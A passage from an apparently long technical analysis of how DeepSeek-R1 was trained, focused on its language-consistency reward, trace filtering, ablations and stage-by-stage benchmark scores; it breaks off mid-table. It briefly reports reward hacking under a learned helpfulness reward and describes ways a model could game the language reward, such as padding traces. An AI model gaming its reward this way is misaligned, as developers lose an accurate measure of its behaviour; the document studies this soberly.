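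These effects are modest, but they are in the direction DeepSeek warned about. Neither experiment varied the trace's voice, so they are evidence about the effect of showing a trace, and only indirect evidence about the effect of writing it in the first person. A direct test would show people the same argument in two versions, one with R1's "I" and "hmm" and one in R1-Zero's more impersonal style.

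### What rewriting may have thrown away

The other caveat is that DeepSeek might have lost something by editing the traces. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", which follows from their original reason for skipping fine-tuning. If R1-Zero had found better, less human ways to reason, rewriting its traces in a human conversational style could easily have removed them.

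In January, DeepSeek had used the word "potential" to make nearly the opposite point, that data shaped by human priors led to better performance. Both points could be true, since human priors might help with the problems today's models face but get in the way later. A simple test would be to fine-tune one copy of V3-Base on raw R1-Zero traces and another on the rewritten versions, then give both the same reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported no such comparison, so there is no evidence for or against the caveat.

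### Was R1 trained without supervised examples?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised warm-up, but R1's first checkpoint learned from reasoning examples that humans had selected. People rewrote some of these examples and checked the rest. The finished model also learned from some 600,000 traces generated by Dev2. Descriptions of DeepSeek's work often overlook this difference between the two models. Scientific American, for example, reported that DeepSeek used "pure reinforcement learning" to create R1, rewarding it for correct answers instead of teaching it to follow human-selected reasoning examples.

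Most of the reasoning in R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero, so the annotators didn't have to solve thousands of hard problems themselves. They edited solutions that R1-Zero had found by trial and error, and DeepSeek-V3 edited others. DeepSeek could therefore claim with some justification that R1's ability to reason, though not its way of writing, owed little to human demonstrations.

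## The language-consistency reward and the filters that followed it

Each trace in the cold-start data was in one language, but Dev1's traces often mixed languages again during reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts were in several languages. In response, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, and later removed mixed-language traces from the data used to train the final model.

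*DeepSeek-R1* reports the language mixing in its account of the first round of reinforcement learning, which turned Dev1 into Dev2. In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues moved the same sentence to their account of the second round. Both versions introduce the language reward in the first round, so the mixing had presumably returned by the second. "Several languages" probably means two, because all the training questions were in Chinese or English.

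### Why the mixing returned

Little in the training would have preserved Dev1's language habits. The accuracy and format rewards didn't depend on language, and the penalty for drifting from a reference model was as weak as it had been for R1-Zero. GRPO's limit on the size of each update was also loose. At DeepSeek's setting, a successful output could become 11 times as likely before the limit took effect. Guo and colleagues wrote that a low setting stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

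Reinforcement learning can almost eliminate reasoning in the language of the question, even in a model trained to reason that way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. On a set of mathematics problems, 59% to 97% of its reasoning steps were then in the language of the question, depending on the language. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the share fell to about 3% for French and lower for the other four, while accuracy rose in all five.

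That model mostly switched to English instead of mixing languages, so the result is only a partial parallel to Dev1. The French AI company Mistral reported a closer parallel in *Magistral* (2025), which describes its first reasoning models. In early experiments without a language constraint, the outputs frequently mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral found them coherent but undesirable for users. Mistral was training its own models, so DeepSeek's base model can't be the whole explanation for language mixing.

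### The formula

DeepSeek's reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

Language reward = target-language words in the trace / all words in the trace

A trace entirely in the target language gets 1, and a trace with one foreign word in ten gets 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, without scaling it down. With the accuracy and format rewards from R1-Zero's training, a reasoning trace could earn up to 3:

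Total reward = accuracy reward + format reward + language reward

The January preprint mentions only the accuracy and language-consistency rewards in the sum. Leaving out the format reward makes no difference to the advantages if every trace uses the tags properly.

Suppose the model writes four traces for one question. All four reach the right answer and use the tags properly, but they differ in language:

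| Share in the target language | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.82 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | −1.63 |

The mean reward is 2.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. Without the language reward, all four traces would have the same total and the model would learn nothing from the question. The language reward alone therefore determines which traces training makes more likely.

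GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the differences hardly matters in a group like this. Shares of 1.0, 1.0, 0.99 and 0.97 would give exactly the same four advantages, so a trace with 3% foreign words would be discouraged as strongly as one with 30%. This helps to remove the last few stray words, but small errors in counting words could also have a large effect. In *Magistral*, Mistral scaled advantages across a larger batch instead of within each group, so a tiny difference in reward stays tiny relative to the others in the batch.

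The advantages are also the same if all four answers are wrong, since every total falls by 1. R1-Zero learned nothing about accuracy from such questions. Under the new reward, training makes the wrong traces that use a single language more likely, including their mistakes. This is one way the language reward might lower a model's scores, though DeepSeek did not say whether it happened.

### Language against correctness

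When some answers are right and others are wrong, correctness usually matters more than language consistency. A correct trace with 70% of its words in the target language gets a reward of 2.7, while a wrong trace entirely in the target language gets 2.0. They would tie only if the correct trace had no words in the target language, as when the model solves an English question entirely in Chinese.

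However, a correct trace with mixed languages can earn more than a wrong one and still become less likely, because its advantage depends on the whole group. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. Suppose that on an easy question, 14 traces are right and in one language, one is right but mixed, and one is wrong. On a hard question, only one trace is right and in one language, one is right but mixed, and 14 are wrong. If the wrong traces are all in the target language, the advantages are:

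| Trace | Total reward | Advantage on the easy question | Advantage on the hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, share 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.33 | +3.12 |
| Right, share 0.7 | 2.7 | −0.88 | +2.08 |
| Wrong, share 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.70 | −0.37 |

Training discourages the mixed trace on the easy question but strongly reinforces it on the hard one, so the language reward has the most influence on questions the model can already solve. If mixing languages helped with very hard problems, the reward would do little to stop it there until the model learned to solve them in one language.

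### What the reward misses

DeepSeek did not discuss the formula's weaknesses in either paper, but several follow from the arithmetic. Fluent nonsense in the target language scores 1, and so does a trace that skips steps, uses undefined symbols or repeats a paragraph ten times. The accuracy reward gives some protection, since nonsense rarely leads to a right answer, but a trace can be correct and still be very hard to follow.

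The reward also doesn't depend on where the foreign words appear. In a 5,000-word trace, 100 Chinese words reduce it by 0.02 whether they are scattered as single words or make up the paragraph with the key step. An English reader could probably guess the scattered words but would be unable to follow the argument if that paragraph were in Chinese.

A model can also raise its share of target-language words by adding more of them. If a trace has 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones, its English share is 0.9. Adding 1,000 words of English padding would raise this to 0.95 without removing any of the Chinese. I have seen no evidence that R1 learned to do this.

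Wang and colleagues documented a model gaming a language reward, including an example in which low-quality Thai text still passed a language detector. In their tests, methods that checked the language of a whole response at once were more vulnerable to this. DeepSeek's word count should be harder to game with stray foreign words, but it doesn't measure meaning either.

Other developers measure language consistency differently and give it different weights in the reward. Mistral gives a bonus of 0.1 if a classifier finds that the question, trace and answer are all in the same language, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. M-Thinker, a training method described in *Think Natively* (2025), deducts a full point if it detects any language other than the question's in the trace or the answer. Wang and colleagues score each line of the trace separately and require a minimum share of lines in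 the target language, which they raise from 10% to 95% during training.

| Method | What earns the full language reward | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Every word of the trace is in the target language | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| *Magistral* | Question, trace and answer are in the same language | 0 or 0.1 |
| *Think Natively* | Only the question's language appears in the trace and answer | −1 or 0 |
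| Wang and colleagues | Enough lines of the trace are in the target language | 0 or 0.1 |

DeepSeek's version has the advantage of rewarding partial improvement, whereas under M-Thinker's rule, a trace that cuts its foreign words from 30% to 1% gains nothing. Wang and colleagues' version avoids two of the problems above because it gives the language bonus only for correct answers and gives no reward at all to traces that fail a separate repetition check.

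### What counts as a word

DeepSeek did not explain how it counted words, and the method can greatly change the result for mathematics and code. In a trace with 600 English words and 400 mathematical symbols, the share of English words is 0.6 if the symbols count as words that belong to no language, and 1.0 if the program removes them before counting. Under the first rule, a model could raise its reward by writing its equations out in words, which would make the trace longer and probably harder to check.

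Code and technical terms raise the same difficulty. Programming languages take most of their keywords from English, so a Chinese trace about a Python program might lose reward for quoting the program. Names and borrowed terms could also lower its reward. Mistral removes formulas and code before identifying the language, while Wang and colleagues remove mathematical content and ignore lines that have no ordinary language left. DeepSeek may have done something similar, but it doesn't mention this in either of its papers.

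Chinese also has no spaces between words, so a program has to count characters or divide the text into words first. If a trace has 90 English words and a six-character Chinese phrase that divides into three words, the English share is 0.94 when the program counts each Chinese character and 0.97 when it counts each Chinese word.

Word counts can also understate how consistent a trace is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured several models' traces by sentence and by token, and the share in the requested language was always lower when measured by token. The study suggests this is because single tokens are hard to assign to a language and sentences contain borrowed or quoted words. A trace that any reader would call English might therefore score a little under 1. In a group where every answer is right, GRPO would magnify that small error into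 a real advantage or disadvantage.

DeepSeek didn't define the "target language" either. It most naturally means the language of the question, which is the language DeepSeek had V3 translate the cold-start traces into. Some cases remain unclear, such as an English request to explain a Chinese poem.

### Filtering Dev2's traces

Once the first round of reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, DeepSeek used Dev2 to write training data for the next model. It sampled several responses to each question, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The need for a language filter suggests that the reward had not eliminated mixing, but DeepSeek did not report how many traces the filter removed.

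This stage used a broader range of questions than earlier stages, which had used only questions whose answers a rule could check. For some of the new questions, DeepSeek-V3 compared Dev2's answer with a reference answer and judged whether it was correct. The prompt for this step, printed in Guo and colleagues' supplement, does not include readability as a criterion.

The filter had an advantage over a reward because DeepSeek applied it to traces Dev2 had already written, so Dev2 could not adapt to it. During reinforcement learning, the model changes thousands of times in response to the same measure, so it can learn to score well in ways that don't help a reader.

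However, a filter can only select from the traces it is given, and a strict one would favor short traces, which are less likely to contain a language switch. Sampling several responses per question would partly offset this.

The rule about code seems to have been fairly narrow. In the supplement's example of a programming trace, the model's reasoning includes three short, complete functions. They appear as plain text, not in markdown code blocks, so the filter may have caught only code formatted in those blocks.

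DeepSeek combined the reasoning traces with about 200,000 other examples, many of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. For some of these, V3 wrote a trace as well as an answer, and human annotators checked the results for accuracy. Simple messages such as "hello" got no trace at all. The supplement breaks down the full set:

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
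| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The first four rows add up to about 627,000, more than the 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek reported. The difference may come from software engineering tasks, which DeepSeek described as non-reasoning data but may have listed under code.

This second round of fine-tuning would take about 12,600 updates, at two passes over the data and 128 examples per update, compared with at most a few hundred for the cold start. Because DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, any tendency Dev2 had to mix languages could reach the new model only through the training examples, which DeepSeek had just filtered.

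### The second round of reinforcement learning

The fine-tuned model, Dev3, then went through another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning to become R1. Guo and colleagues gave the reward as

Reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward again consists of accuracy and format rewards. The general reward covers requests with no checkable answer, such as writing tasks, and combines a format reward with scores from neural networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The January preprint's account of this round doesn't mention a language reward, but the *Nature* paper includes it in the formula and says it applied to both kinds of data.

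DeepSeek trained a network to score helpfulness but applied it only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety network scored the whole response, but for harmful content rather than readability. The language-consistency reward was therefore still the only part of the reward that directly favored a more readable trace.

DeepSeek also used the general requests and their learned rewards only in the last 400 steps, because training with these rewards for longer led to reward hacking. In a test in the supplement, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

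For this round, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. It did not explain why 1.0 had worked in the first round but not in the second. The language reward could not have solved this problem, since text can be incoherent even when it is entirely in English.

A lower temperature also makes language switches rarer. At a temperature of T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an English word has a 99% chance at a temperature of 1.0 and a Chinese word has 1%, the Chinese word's chance falls to about 0.14% at 0.7. Some of the consistency users see in R1 may therefore come from the recommended temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 rather than its training.

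### Questions in a third language

When asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese, such as French, R1 tends to reason in English and can answer in English too. Guo and colleagues listed this limitation under "language mixing", but a trace written entirely in English doesn't mix languages. It is in the wrong language, and a French speaker who doesn't know English can't read any of it.

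They suggested that the bilingual base model might be responsible here too. The choice of training questions is a simpler explanation and may also play a part. Every question was in Chinese or English, so the language reward never rewarded R1 for reasoning in French.

Mistral's experience suggests that training on questions in more languages would have helped. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and instructed the model to use the language of the question. *Magistral* reports that the model could then write traces in other languages, including some that Mistral had not translated problems into. Mistral started from a different base model, so the same change might not have worked as well for DeepSeek.

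Other reasoning models behaved similarly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that such models tended to fall back on English even when explicitly told to use another language, and sometimes used Chinese instead.

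## What the remedies cost in benchmark scores

In its January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek wrote that the language-consistency reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", but that it kept the reward because people prefer readable output. It found the degradation through ablation experiments, in which developers repeat a training run with one component removed to see its effect. DeepSeek gave no figures for the loss and didn't say which model or benchmarks it had used, and no more precise estimate was public for the next eight months.

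### The ablation published in September

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Guo and colleagues described an ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on examples prepared for R1. They trained it by reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language reward and once without it. During training, they measured language consistency, accuracy on AIME, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

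Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The two versions did about equally well in mathematics, and the version with the reward did slightly worse at programming. Guo and colleagues showed these results as curves and gave no final scores in the text, so even in September they had not given a figure for the drop in performance.

The labels on the consistency chart run from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model trained without the reward kept the great majority of its words in the target language. The reward was correcting fairly mild language mixing in this model. It might lower benchmark scores more in a model that mixed languages more heavily, as R1-Zero may have done.

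The chart also measures success by the quantity that the reward trained. Training a model on a measure usually improves it, so the stable curve is good evidence that the reward worked as designed but weaker evidence that people found the traces easier to read. Guo and colleagues wrote that the reward "aligns with human preferences", but published no ratings from readers of the two versions.

### How far to trust the result

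Guo and colleagues reported no repeated runs or error bars. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from outputs it samples at random, so two runs with identical settings can end with different scores, and a small gap between single runs could be due to chance.

The reassuring result in mathematics has the same problem. The 2024 AIME has two papers of 15 questions each, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a loss of a point or two would be easy to miss. The published evidence is compatible with a small loss in mathematics and with no loss in programming.

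The model was also far smaller than R1. The released 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME and 37.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 79.8% and 65.9% for R1. A larger model may be better at carrying out the same argument in either language, in which case the reward would lower R1's scores less than it lowered the small model's. But if only a strong model learns techniques that depend on switching languages, the small model had few of them to lose, and the test understates how much the reward would lower R1's scores.

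It isn't clear what data the small model was trained on before the ablation. Guo and colleagues wrote that it "uses the same cold start data as DeepSeek-R1", which should mean the few thousand rewritten traces. Elsewhere in the supplement, they wrote that DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 later examples, with no reinforcement learning. They may have trained a special version for the ablation and given it the released model's name, or they may have used "cold start" loosely to mean any data used to train a model before reinforcement learning.

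If the model had learned from the 800,000 examples, its training text was already free of mixed-language traces, because DeepSeek had removed them. The test would then resemble R1's second round of reinforcement learning, which started from Dev3, more than the first, which started from Dev1. There would have been less language mixing to correct than in the first round, so the reward might have lowered benchmark scores less. But the decline in consistency without the reward would then mean that clean training data was not enough to keep a model in one language, which would support DeepSeek's decision to use the reward in both rounds.

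Both benchmarks also consist of English questions. DeepSeek trained R1 on Chinese questions too, and the ablation doesn't measure how the reward affects accuracy on those.

Guo and colleagues did not explain why programming scores fell but mathematics scores didn't. If the difference is real, it could come from the way DeepSeek counted words. Counting variable names and symbols as foreign would discourage the model from drafting code in its trace. In that case, fixing the count would recover the loss without bringing back mixed languages.

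DeepSeek published no such comparison for the full-size model. Cost was probably not the obstacle, since DeepSeek put the cost of all R1's training at about $82,000, and repeating only the first round without the language reward would have cost less.

### Scores at each stage

The best evidence about the full-size model is a set of scores for R1-Zero, the three intermediate checkpoints and the finished R1, which Guo and colleagues published in the main *Nature* paper. It covers 20 benchmarks. Five of them are enough to show the main pattern:

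- AIME 2024 is the American high-school mathematics contest.
- CNMO 2024 is the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad.
- GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
- LiveCodeBench here means programming contest problems from August 2024 to January 2025.
- IF-Eval tests obedience to instructions about form, such as a request for a summary in XML with fewer than four sentences.

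The first four scores are Pass@1, the average percentage of attempts that are correct. The IF-Eval score is the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
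| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1, the model fine-tuned on the cold-start data, scored much lower than R1-Zero, by 18.9 points on AIME, 30.1 on CNMO and 9.7 on GPQA. The language reward can't have caused these drops, because DeepSeek introduced it only in the next stage, when the three scores rose by 15.0, 15.9 and 4.6 points. If the reward held the model back, much larger gains in that stage outweighed the loss, and its size can't be worked out from these figures.

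"Fall" is also slightly misleading, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and Dev1 separately from V3-Base, the first by reinforcement learning and the second by a brief round of imitation. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME was 15.6% when its run began. Measured from there, the cold-start data took V3-Base to 59.0%, about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's final score. Some of that gain may only reflect Dev1 learning to finish its answers properly, but V3-Base evidently learned a great deal from a few thousand readable traces.

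### Was the small dataset to blame?

Guo and colleagues attributed Dev1's weaker reasoning to the cold-start dataset's limited size. They didn't test this by varying its size, but Dev3's score offers some support. DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base again with the same settings but about 800,000 examples, and it scored 78.1% on AIME before any reinforcement learning of its own. So imitating readable traces does not in itself limit a model to Dev1's level.

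Dev3 learned from better traces than Dev1, as well as more of them, so quality could account for part of the difference in their scores. Dev3's traces came mostly from Dev2, while Dev1's were mostly edited versions of R1-Zero's. But R1-Zero was at least as good as Dev2 at contest mathematics, so a weak source of examples doesn't obviously explain Dev1's low scores in that subject.

Results were similar with a smaller model. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size reached 72.6% after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples without reinforcement learning, and it also did better at science and programming. A weaker model can therefore improve more by training on a strong model's readable traces than through its own reinforcement learning. The comparison didn't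 test unedited traces, which might have worked even better.

The scores on easier mathematics also fit the idea that Dev1 hadn't had enough practice. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that strong models mostly solve, Dev1 scored 94.2%, close to R1-Zero's 95.9%. It fell further behind on harder contests, where a model has more need of long arguments and recovery from mistakes.

Dev3 also provides a rough check on whether filtering Dev2's traces lowered benchmark scores. Dev3 was trained on the traces that passed DeepSeek's filter, and it beat Dev2 by 4.1 points on AIME, 3.4 on CNMO, 0.5 on GPQA and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek had also thrown out wrong answers, which probably explains much of the improvement. The filter may still have removed some useful traces, but not so many that Dev3 fell behind Dev2 on these tests.

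### Programming went the other way

The cold start did not lower every reasoning score. Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench and also had a higher rating on Codeforces, 1,534 against 1,444. Guo and colleagues broke down the LiveCodeBench scores by difficulty:

| Problems | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 58.8 | 73.3 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.5 |
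| Hard | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |

R1-Zero may have scored lower because some of its correct programs were badly formatted. The automatic checker accepts only code inside a marked Python block, and R1-Zero was poor at following formatting instructions. But it passed 98.1% of the easy problems, so it must nearly always have used the block correctly on those. Formatting can explain much of the gap only if R1-Zero omitted the block more often on harder problems.

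Trace length may matter more, because DeepSeek capped benchmark outputs at 32,768 tokens and a model that reaches the cap before writing its program gets no credit. R1-Zero tended to write more than R1, nearly twice as much in ARC Prize's puzzle tests. If Dev1 also wrote less than R1-Zero, it would have hit the cap less often on hard problems. DeepSeek did not publish the share of outputs that hit the cap.

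The cold-start data, which drew on thousands of contest problems, may also have improved V3-Base's programming. The benefit didn't extend to practical software work at first. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, the score fell from 12.2% for R1-Zero to 6.7% for Dev1, then rose to 25.6% for Dev2 and 53.3% for R1.

The cold start helped most clearly on IF-Eval, where Dev1 scored 25.1 points higher than R1-Zero. The next round of reinforcement learning barely changed this score. Most of the remaining gains came after DeepSeek added general examples and, in the final round, rewards for helpfulness. IF-Eval measures whether the final answer has the right form, so these gains are not evidence that the traces became more readable.

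### Where R1 remains behind R1-Zero

R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on 14 of the 20 benchmarks, but it was still 9.3 points behind on CNMO and 4.3 behind on GPQA. Guo and colleagues marked R1-Zero's scores on both as statistically significant but didn't specify which models the test compared. They reported 64 attempts per question for AIME and GPQA but gave no number for CNMO.

These gaps look like the price of readable reasoning, but the two models differed in several other ways.

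Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the output limit from 32,768 tokens, which raised the model's accuracy. R1's first round of training kept the 32,768-token limit, and its second round kept most of the first round's settings. R1-Zero couldn't use the extra length on the benchmarks because output was capped there too, but it could have learned from long successful traces that R1's training would have cut short.

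R1-Zero also had more reinforcement learning, in a run that took about two and a half times as many chip-hours as all of R1's training. DeepSeek did not publish the number of steps in R1's first round, but according to the January preprint, it continued that round until the model stopped improving at reasoning. That makes a simple shortage of training less likely, although a model that stops improving under one output limit can start improving again under a higher one.

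Unlike R1-Zero, which trained only on reasoning problems, R1 also learned to write, translate and chat. Science questions make up roughly a quarter of the reasoning problems that Guo and colleagues listed for reinforcement learning, but only 1.3% of the 800,000 examples used to train Dev3. The change in data may help explain why the stages after Dev2 hardly narrowed the gap with R1-Zero on GPQA, but it can't explain why Dev2 was already five points behind.

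Four of the six benchmarks on which R1 trails R1-Zero have a Chinese connection. They are CNMO, C-Eval (exam questions, 92.8% for R1-Zero and 91.8% for R1), CLUEWSC (working out what pronouns refer to, 93.1% and 92.8%), and C-SimpleQA (short factual questions, 66.4% and 63.7%). The language reward might have hurt R1 by making it reason about Chinese questions in Chinese.

The scores at each stage don't support that suspicion. The C-Eval score fell to 85.7% in Dev1, before DeepSeek introduced the reward, and recovered to 91.9% in Dev2, when the reward was in use. The CNMO score also fell and then recovered. The lead on CLUEWSC is tiny, and the January preprint attributes R1's weakness on C-SimpleQA to safety training, which made it refuse some questions. The reward may still have hurt performance specifically in Chinese, since none of these comparisons isolates its effect, but there is no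 good evidence here that it did.

There is little outside evidence on how the remedies affected performance overall. In ARC Prize's puzzle tests, R1's score was close to R1-Zero's and no worse, and R1 cost an average of $0.06 to run, compared with $0.11 for R1-Zero.

To measure how readability affects benchmark scores, DeepSeek would have needed to give Dev1 the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, with the same questions, output limit and number of steps. Comparing the result with R1-Zero would have measured the effect of the cold start, and running the training with and without the language reward would have measured the effect of the reward. The published scores combine both effects with those of everything else that changed.

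### Did human-designed patterns improve performance?

The evidence for DeepSeek's January claim that human priors had improved performance now looks weaker than it did then. R1-Zero's original AIME score was 71.0%, 8.8 points below R1's. Its revised score is 1.9 points below R1's, a difference of just over half a question.

Dev1 and Dev2 are a better test of the claim than R1 because R1 had further training. Across the 20 benchmarks, Dev1 did better than R1-Zero on 9 and worse on 11. Dev2 did better than R1-Zero on 11, worse on 8 and the same on MATH-500.

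Dev2 scored higher than R1-Zero in programming, general knowledge in English, and following instructions. It scored lower in contest mathematics, graduate-level science and all three Chinese-language tests. DeepSeek's claim is therefore true of only some abilities, which do not include the hard mathematics for which R1-Zero was best known.

This comparison may be a little unfair to Dev2, which had less than half as much computing time as R1-Zero and a lower output limit than R1-Zero's final one. A fairer comparison would use R1-Zero's score just before DeepSeek doubled its output limit, but Guo and colleagues didn't state that score. DeepSeek didn't explain why it revised the January figure, but if the original 71.0% came from an earlier point in the run, Dev2's 74.0% would beat R1-Zero's score at that point. The cold start might then have helped even in mathematics, and the longer limit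 would explain R1-Zero's later lead.

Even clearly higher scores for Dev2 would not prove that the human design of the cold-start data caused the improvement. The data also gave V3-Base thousands of solutions with correct answers, and hard-to-read solutions with correct answers might have raised its scores just as much.

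## Outside counts of language mixing, and tests of forcing one language

DeepSeek published no figure for how often R1-Zero mixed languages. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured this in R1-Zero, R1 and several related models for *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. In their test, R1 mixed languages in more of its answers than R1-Zero did, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 with a reward for keeping to one language. They also argued that mixing helps a model reason, in which case the reward would have discouraged something useful.

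### Counting switches

Li and colleagues gave each model the 500 problems in MATH-500, once in English and once in a Chinese translation that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected. They then used a program to look for places where an answer switched between English and Chinese.

Mathematical notation complicates this, because Chinese mathematicians also write "sin" and "ABC" in Latin letters. The program first deleted formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters, then searched for runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters. It ignored single letters, function names and groups of two or three capitals, which usually name points in a diagram. It recorded a switch wherever a run of one kind followed a run of the other. A Chinese sentence that uses the English word "undefined" and then continues in Chinese therefore contains two switches.

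These are the results for the Chinese questions. The QwQ models are reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens outside the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
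| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |

Neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched languages on the English school mathematics questions. With no switches in 500 answers, the true rate for questions and settings like these is probably below 1%.

R1-Zero switched languages in about one in nine answers to Chinese questions, which fits DeepSeek's later statement that the model "occasionally" combined the two languages. R1's rate is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's account, because R1 switched in two and a half times as many answers as R1-Zero, even after DeepSeek used rewritten traces, a language reward and a filter to make its reasoning more readable.

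R1-Zero did worse by another measure, with 0.82% of its tokens outside the question's language, compared with 0.38% for R1. The average number of switches per mixed answer helps explain this. R1-Zero averaged about two, enough for one passage of English and a return to Chinese. R1 averaged about 16 but used less English in total, so most switches must have been for only a word or a short phrase. Someone who reads only Chinese might cope better with R1's scattered English terms than with a whole passage.

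The token share also includes answers written entirely in the wrong language, and the published figures don't separate these from answers that mix languages. About four such wrong-language answers among the 500 would account for all of R1-Zero's 0.82%.

### Why R1 came out worse

Li and colleagues noted that their result conflicted with DeepSeek's paper and suggested that their own use of greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most likely next token, might explain it. If an English word has a 5% chance of coming next in a Chinese sentence, ordinary sampling will sometimes choose it, but greedy decoding will always pass over it for a more likely one. Their count therefore includes only switches in which the first token of the new language was the model's top choice.

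This would favor R1-Zero if most of its language switches were unlikely slips, while most of R1's were English terms it used routinely. Repeating the count at DeepSeek's recommended temperature of 0.6 would have tested this explanation.

DeepSeek had also warned that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. Li and colleagues kept doubling the length limit until an answer ended or started to loop. A loop containing one English phrase adds two switches each time it repeats, so a few looping answers could account for much of R1's average of 4.39 switches. They would affect the 27.1% figure much less, because each answer counts only once toward it.

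The choice of questions matters too, because R1-Zero solves nearly all of MATH-500 and mixing seems to increase with difficulty. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* tested this with logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Adding characters increased mixing for most of the models and languages tested. Mixing was also more common in science and mathematics questions than in humanities questions. Both DeepSeek models might therefore mix languages more on the hard contest problems they became known for.

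The same study tested R1 at a temperature of 0.6, but left out R1-Zero for lack of computing resources. It identified the language of each line in a trace and calculated the entropy of those labels, which is 0 if every line is in one language and rises as the lines divide more evenly among several. R1 scored 0.02 on English puzzles, 0.08 on Chinese, 0.22 on Hindi and 0.48 on French. Under ordinary sampling, then, R1 also mixed languages more in Chinese than in English, but it mixed them even more in Hindi and French. These figures can't confirm the 27.1%, because a line of Chinese with one English word in it would normally still count as Chinese.

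Many of the switches that Li and colleagues counted may not bother readers much. In answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages the most, they found four common patterns. The model used short foreign phrases where they were more precise or took fewer tokens, technical terms in English such as "polynomial long division", and stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". It also sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem. A Chinese student who has studied mathematics in English could probably follow the first three patterns, but someone who knows only Chinese could not follow an answer after a complete change of language.

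### Does reinforcement learning favor mixing?

Li and colleagues argued that mixing grows when training rewards only correct answers. In the Qwen family, 14.8% of the base model's Chinese answers contained a language switch, compared with 8.8% for the chat model and 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview, which was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

DeepSeek's models don't show the same pattern. R1-Zero is V3-Base with only reinforcement learning added, and it mixed languages in a third as many answers as V3-Base. Li and colleagues reasonably set V3-Base aside because it tended to ramble without stopping, but that leaves no usable figure for R1-Zero before reinforcement learning. They called their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because the models they compared also differed in other ways.

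For more direct evidence, they followed one small model, Tina-Open-RS1, through training. It is the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, trained further with GRPO. At several points in the run, they collected answers to English MATH-500 problems and compared the average scores of mixed-language and single-language answers.

| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Score when mixed | Score in one language |
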